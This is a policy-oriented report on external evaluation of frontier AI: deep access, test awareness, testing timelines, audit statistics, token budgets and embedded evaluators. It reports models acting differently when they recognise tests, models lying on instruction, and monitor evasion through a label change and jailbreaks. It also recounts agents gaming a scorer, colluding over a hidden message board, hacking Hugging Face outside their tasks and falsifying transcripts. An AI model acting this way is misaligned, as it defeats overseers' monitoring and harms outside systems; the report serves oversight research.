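A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a black-box evaluation and still be dangerous in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with Brundage's institute AVERI, gives this as its main argument for deeper access.

The most direct evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are good evidence that thinking about a test affected o3's behaviour. Evaluators with standard black-box access could not run this experiment, because they can at most read the reasoning.

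Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. The model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

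Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least a model's raw reasoning text, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the company can. More generally, it thinks outsiders should have access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo suggests that EU guidelines could define "state of the art" access along these lines. That definition would include activations, which Charnock and colleagues had thought were not yet part of the standard.

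Apollo goes too far in saying that evaluators must assume a model's awareness of being tested always affects black-box results. The rate nearly doubled in one experiment on one model, and Transluce's August 2026 study found only small average effects. Awareness also matters less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, because the success proves the ability whether or not the model recognised the test. Apollo's argument is much stronger for tests of whether a model will deceive people or break rules when it thinks nobody is checking.

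Apollo has a commercial interest in rules that require more elaborate tests, but its case for equal access is persuasive. If a company's own staff needed to examine activations before trusting a result, outsiders who cannot examine them have less reason to trust their own results. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR is concerned that a better-behaved successor might simply have learned to avoid detection, and it thinks evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

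### How long do evaluators get?

Deeper tests also take longer. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the model's release on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

The table gives other testing periods before release. Most come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports with help from an AI model. The list includes only disclosed periods, so it may not represent the whole industry.

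| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
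| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Every 2026 testing period in the table is less than a third as long. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, gives no testing period.

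METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to the Code's figure. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is 20 working days before the day of release, but only 17 up to and including the day METR shared its results. In that time, METR measured the model's abilities, reviewed the model's reasoning for cheating and sandbagging, and asked OpenAI the questions on its new checklist. METR considered the evaluation a big step forward, but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

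METR's diary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a testing period can shrink. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected METR's results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, only two days after learning of the bug, although the evaluation officially took two weeks. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, but could not complete a fully fair comparison of different scaffolding.

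Better access can save evaluators some time. Log-probabilities, for instance, let them estimate a model's behaviour from fewer samples. But evaluators can make little use of hundreds of pages of company documents if they have only three days for testing.

### Can companies share models securely?

Companies worry that deeper access could help someone steal a model, copy its design or bypass its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from frontier AI companies. Google, which develops frontier models itself, supported the project. Their framework covers closed models and private evaluators, not government regulators.

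The result is a matrix of access types and security risks. A "high" rating means that the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, "medium" means that the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
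|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They call their ratings indicative and base them on research, public incidents and expert opinion. The matrix does not show how much risk is added by giving an evaluator access. For example, they rate the ability to send prompts "high" risk for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already send prompts to a released model.

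Most of the incidents they describe don't involve evaluators either. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a good argument against sending researchers a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them examine activations through an interface the company controls.

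The proposed protections against theft include systems from which evaluators cannot export data and secure enclaves, which are computing environments that hide data even from other software on the same machine. Companies would record and review evaluators' sessions, and contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. To stop outsiders from using an evaluator's account, Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Developers would be responsible for the technical measures and would share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators.

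Hurel and colleagues worry most about the ability to change a model, but the list of protections has no separate entry for tampering. They suggest isolated fine-tuning as a protection against bypassed safeguards. It would also limit tampering, because an evaluator could change a separate copy that the company never offers to customers and deletes after the test.

Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tested secure enclaves for evaluations, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Expiring credentials and security keys, by contrast, are already common in other industries. Companies could therefore let evaluators keep their current black-box access for longer without waiting for new security technology.

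## How far can more data and computing power make up for limited access?

An evaluator who cannot look inside a model can still ask it more questions, which makes estimates more precise, and let it work longer on each task, which gives it more chance to succeed. Whether this makes up for limited access depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### How many queries are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool recommends men more often than women. The auditor submits n₁ applications from men and n₂ from women, and the tool recommends a share p₁ of the men and p₂ of the women. The estimated gap is p₁ − p₂. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true gap by chance, is:

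√(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. If the tool recommends about half of each group, a margin of ±0.05 takes about 770 applications per group. Halving the margin takes four times as many applications, and a margin of ±0.01 takes about 19,200 per group.

The auditor can often use fewer applications by submitting each one twice with only the name changed. The tool will usually make the same decision both times, so most of the chance variation between applicants cancels out. If the paired decisions have a correlation of 0.8, about 155 pairs give the ±0.05 margin. But this method measures only the effect of the name, and a tool could still treat men and women differently because of other details in their applications.

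Evaluators of dangerous behaviour more often want to show that it almost never happens. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator who sees no misbehaviour in 300 tests can therefore put the rate below about 1%. To put it below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 tests without misbehaviour.

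Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, but they often aren't. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a reworded version. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and words each one in 30 ways, for 3,000 tests. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%.

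The bound also applies only to the kinds of question the evaluator asked. An attacker will search for a prompt that works, and a model that recognises tests may behave well in all 30,000.

An auditor could have the developer do some of the sampling without having to trust the developer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes mathematical protocols in which a model's owner runs most of the evaluations needed to support a statistical claim, and an auditor checks a much smaller number. This would help most when a person has to grade each answer. The protocols apply to a fixed model and an agreed scoring rule, so the auditor would still have to check that customers get the same model.

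### Comparing access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far one of these resources can replace another. It simulates three kinds of audit and varies how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries they can make, and how much computing power their method uses.

In each audit, a small neural network called a "probe" stands in for the auditor and produces a verdict from whatever the auditor can see. Unlike the probes in the previous section, which classified a model's activations, this one may receive only the model's answers. The researchers train the probe on examples with known correct verdicts, then score it on new ones. They repeat this for every combination of resources, measuring compute as the number of parameters in the probe.

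On a map of the audit scores, level curves connect combinations of resources that give the same score, as contour lines connect points at the same height. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to much access and few queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

| Audit | Models audited | What the auditor can see, from least to most access | Queries |
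|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 4–100 per estimate |
| Manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 1–1,400 per model |
| Lie detection | Four open-weight language models | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100–3,000 per model |

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The auditor gets the layer nearest the output first.

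The probe estimates a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average decisions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues score the probe by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. If two classifiers have true gaps of 0.20 and 0.10 and the probe estimates 0.15 and 0.13, the errors are 0.05 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error is 0.04.

Access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The benefit of more queries makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

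The result for computing power is less useful. A real auditor could calculate the gap by subtracting one average from another, without a neural network. The probes had to learn this calculation from a list of up to 5,450 numbers, and the smallest had only one neuron per layer, so it is not surprising that larger probes did better.

In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different input. For example, a lender whose model rejects an applicant might send the auditor the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model approves. The probe has to distinguish real answers from substitutes.

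The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had, so more data could not make up for the limited access. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly at the higher levels of access.

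The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs on which the model was as confident as on the real input. When they instead picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model's raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. An auditor of a product already on sale may find it easier to send the same queries from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

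The third audit, on lie detection, uses real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one transcript, Llama's reply describes Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as "actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine." The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

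On average, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. The 0.90 result relied on word probabilities, which many outsiders do not get. With the reply text alone, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.86. Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

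The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

For Mistral, the extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer, and for Gemma they helped about as much. The hidden layer helped more on average mainly because of Qwen. An auditor would not know in advance which of these models a new one resembled.

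The experiment may also understate the value of data. Each model had only about 450 statements, with several transcripts for each. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe had been trained on every statement in its training set and was getting repeats, the same problem as rewording a few prompts many times. Transcripts about new statements might have helped more.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new tests, a user with harmful intentions asks a multiple-choice question and the model deliberately picks a different letter from its usual answer. The probe for Llama scored 0.49 and the probe for Mistral 0.47, no better than guessing. For probes with access to hidden layers, extra training transcripts slightly lowered the average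 score on new kinds of lie.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probe isn't given that instruction, but the model is, so the model's hidden layers may carry traces of it. If so, some of the benefit of access in the first test would disappear in an audit of a model that lies without being told to. An auditor who doesn't know how a model might lie should probably spend the budget on many kinds of example before collecting thousands of one kind.

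A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Between 42% and 60% of the transcripts in the main test were lies, but lies might be much rarer in ordinary use. If ten of 10,000 replies were lies, a probe that caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies would flag nine lies and about 500 honest replies.

### What the comparison leaves out

The classifiers in the first two audits are tiny, with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each, and they learned from randomly generated data. The researchers trained the probes on over 1,000 similar classifiers for which they knew the right answers. An auditor checking one company's hiring tool has no comparable set of models, and the framework does not count these models as a resource.

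The level curves are optimistic too, because they show the best of 64 runs, chosen by score on the test. A real auditor could not choose a run this way without already knowing the answers. In one case, a small probe with 3,000 of Mistral's replies and no other access averaged 0.78, but its best run reached 0.81. The lie-detection figures above do not have this problem because they are averages over all 64 runs.

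Goyal and colleagues argue that auditors and companies could bargain over access, data and computing power together. That seems reasonable for fairness audits, where a company that refuses to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead, with little loss to the auditor. For the other two audits, the evidence depends too much on the particular model and type of cheating to establish how much extra data or computing power would make up for a given loss of access.

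The finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies applies only to the size of the probe. The probes had at most about 30,000 parameters per access level, and training one for a given level took less than half a minute on average. Running the audited model takes additional computing power, and for agents the amount can be very large.

### Cheap tests can understate what a model can do

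Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports what happened when the institute raised that limit.

For about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks, models succeeded only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. No model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed a larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

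The institute also estimated time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR uses 50%. For the most capable recent models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate the horizon about sevenfold. The larger budget also made progress look faster, steepening the trend for models released over the past year by about 60%.

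Small token budgets used to matter less. In earlier work with the testing company Irregular, the AI Security Institute explained that most models soon got stuck, so extra tokens mainly added cost. Since November 2025, recent models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In its briefing, AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, though the exact relationship is uncertain. It also says there that token use rises no faster than in proportion to the time a human needs, which would mean that an hour-long task takes at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

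Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's detailed paper on the subject, compared typical published budgets with larger ones. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
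|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The briefing presents software engineering as a clear case for larger budgets, with a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But as the table shows, some published software tests already allow most of that budget. Outsiders who follow the more generous tests would miss little of the gain, though they would miss a lot if they stopped at 1 million tokens to save money. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely.

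McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. In the hacking tests, the model received feedback when it succeeded. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but it would be less realistic for laboratory biology, where someone might wait weeks to find out that the model's advice was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they did not.

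An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. METR pointed out in a July 2026 note that a single score is enough if the curve is flat. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has found only a lower bound. The AI Security Institute now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones.

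More tokens can reveal abilities that a short test misses, without deeper access to the model, but they help much less when the model refuses to attempt the task.

### What agent evaluations cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on a platform for sharing AI models, collects the prices of many public benchmarks. These are some of them:

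| Evaluation | What it covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixing 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent doing general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent entering 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 |

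The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper reports on 21,730 agent runs, which cost about $1.84 each. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times to check whether the agents are reliable would cost about $320,000.

Longer tasks cost far more. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, asks an agent to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 solving one task that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, while many other software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task.

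To show that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 300 runs without a failure. That costs about $550 at the leaderboard's average price, but $780,000 at $2,600 per run. For the longest tasks, outsiders can usually afford to show that a model can do something, but not that it rarely does it.

Evaluators may also lack time. The $2,600 run lasted 19 days, and most of the pre-release testing periods in the previous section were about a week or less. An evaluator with enough money can start hundreds of short runs at once, but cannot make one long run finish sooner if each step depends on the last. Epoch AI allows seven days and up to 10 billion tokens per attempt on its MirrorCode leaderboard, so a single full-length attempt would use up a week's access.

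Spending more also does not guarantee a better test. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffolding cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also reports cases where setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy. The leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on one benchmark with different scaffolding, especially after the team corrected some grading errors. Money may therefore be better spent on a skilled engineer than on a larger token budget.

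Falling prices help less than one might expect. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that a reasoning model can cost less per token but more overall, because it generates more tokens.

### Making the money go further

Evaluators can test models on simple question sets with far less computing power. Hugging Face describes one case where researchers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable method reduces it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. These reductions are less useful for evaluating safety, because a small set of tasks can rank models correctly without showing whether the best one fails once in 100 attempts or once in 1,000.

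Evaluators can also save computing power by no longer repeating a task once the result is clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* introduces optstop, a free tool from the AI Security Institute that identifies during testing which tasks need more runs. If a model has solved one task in all of its first 20 attempts and another in 10 of 20, the next runs should mostly go to the second.

Evaluators could also share more of their results. Hugging Face's article points out that a company, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same test, because published reports often give only a final score. With full records, the next group could spend its money on a new test instead. The article promotes its authors' own format, but any format that includes the prompts, scaffolding and individual results would serve this purpose.

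### Where outsiders can get computing power

Outsiders who study open-weight models mainly need graphics processors, which universities and governments can provide. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to publicly funded computers and to resources that companies have donated. Some valuable work needs fairly little computing power. The probes for the lie-detection audit took about 460 processor-hours in total, which would cost under $1,200 even at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for a high-end chip.

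Public computers help much less with closed models, which outsiders can use only by paying the company's prices or asking for free access. Hugging Face warns that universities, journalists and even government AI safety institutes now run out of money before technical ideas. Public grants to pay for model use would help these groups more than time on a supercomputer.

A company that lets an evaluator use its model for free also decides how thoroughly the evaluator can test it. The company could grant extensive access but set a token budget so small that the model looks safe. Agreements for testing before release should therefore specify a token budget as well as a level of access, and let the evaluator ask for more tokens if the model's score is still rising when they run out.

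## What can evaluators learn by working inside a company?

Even with a large token budget, an evaluator tests only the models that a company chooses to share. AI companies have other models they never release, and their employees use AI agents to write code, run experiments and test other models. The safety of that work depends on what the company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders examine both with access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices.

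### What embedded evaluators can see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, describes three sources of evidence. Evaluators can test live systems, such as the sandboxes (restricted computing environments) where agents run and the monitors that look for bad behaviour. They can interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages. They can also read incident reports, agents' logs and board minutes.

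Evaluators need to compare these sources because any of them can mislead. A policy may describe a safeguard that engineers have since switched off. Employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places evaluators cannot see. However, some may mention worries they have never raised with management.

The first embedded evaluation at a frontier AI company took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. These systems monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing a single setting that altered the label left an agent's activity unmonitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate bug meant that "subagents," which an agent starts to handle parts of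 a task, were not monitored. Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR could also reliably fool the monitors with basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions), even after warning them about the attack.

Testing a finished Claude model would not have revealed the first two flaws, because they were in the software around it. Company statistics can miss such gaps too. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The figure may have been accurate for the activity it covered but a poor guide to the riskiest work. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

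Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training by testing intermediate checkpoints and inspecting a sample of the training tasks. If the model's tendency to deceive rises during training and then falls sharply, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to hide it. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint would not know there was anything to investigate. Their tests might also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor during internal use, long before any release.

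Having evaluators work on site can be safer for a company than giving them deep remote access, which usually means sending credentials over the internet. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year, though the key only gave access to public models. A company can give visiting evaluators its own laptops and check what they take away. But visitors also overhear conversations and see how engineers approach problems, and they keep that knowledge when they leave.

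### Inspectors in power plants and banks

Other industries have hosted inspectors for decades. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps staff permanently at those with assets over $500 billion. Both arrangements have rules to stop inspectors from becoming too close to their hosts. Nuclear inspectors must rotate, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

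These inspectors work for public authorities, and a plant or bank cannot turn them away. AI companies, by contrast, choose their embedded evaluators and negotiate what they may examine. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that the idea of embedding evaluators borrows heavily from nuclear inspection. He objects that many of the organisations offering to do the work share staff, board members and funders with one another and with the AI industry. The precedents are good evidence that inspectors learn a lot from being on site, but much weaker evidence that evaluators who depend on an invitation will report everything they learn.

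AI companies also change their systems far more often than power plants do, so a finding can soon go out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends a continuous presence with public reports at least every quarter. Another weakness of one-off visits is that a company may be more willing to arrange them when it expects a good result.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

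In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

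The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

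OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. None of them covers whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders got or how well OpenAI responded. METR had earlier proposed that investigations like this should also examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three were out of scope, as were the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

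The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps they had identified, for six days in total. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, the team could not rerun the test under different conditions to see what changed the agents' behaviour.

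#### What the investigation established

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

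The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had already found a way to work out the answers but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the unreleased model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that agents had experimented with falsifying their transcripts to show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

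The team got much better evidence by returning to the office. On the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board. To check for missing agents, the team took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 cannot support a much stronger claim, because even if the team had traced every message in it, up to about 3% of all messages could still have come from missing agents, at the 95% confidence level.

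The extra time also let the researchers correct a basic misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they had thought that a term used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, and usually referred to one of the main organisers.

#### What it could not settle

METR could not rule out that some agents had erased evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the software store. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages significantly, because it saw agents try to delete or edit some messages but never saw them succeed.

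A bigger weakness is that AI did most of the reading. To read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, each researcher would have had to read about 70 a day, and many were millions of tokens long. The team therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

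GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it could detect such a lie. A model from another developer would have been a more independent analyst. OpenAI would probably not have allowed confidential transcripts to be sent to a competitor, but the team could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

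The main numbers are fairly reliable because the researchers could check them against the message board and the transcripts. The accounts of what individual agents were thinking are less reliable, since they often came from summaries that nobody had time to verify.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It removed details of how the unreleased model was trained and used, and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

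METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, including OpenAI, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The public therefore got an independent account of the agents' behavior but had to rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of the company's own mistakes.

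### The September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access." The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

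On 18 September Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under this commitment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The company also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

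The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions the same day. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the signatories. Besides independence from the companies, they called for:

- several evaluation organisations at each company, with different expertise and the freedom to disagree publicly
- access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff
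- direct communication with the company's board
- publication of findings and evidence, with only narrow, time-limited redactions
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding

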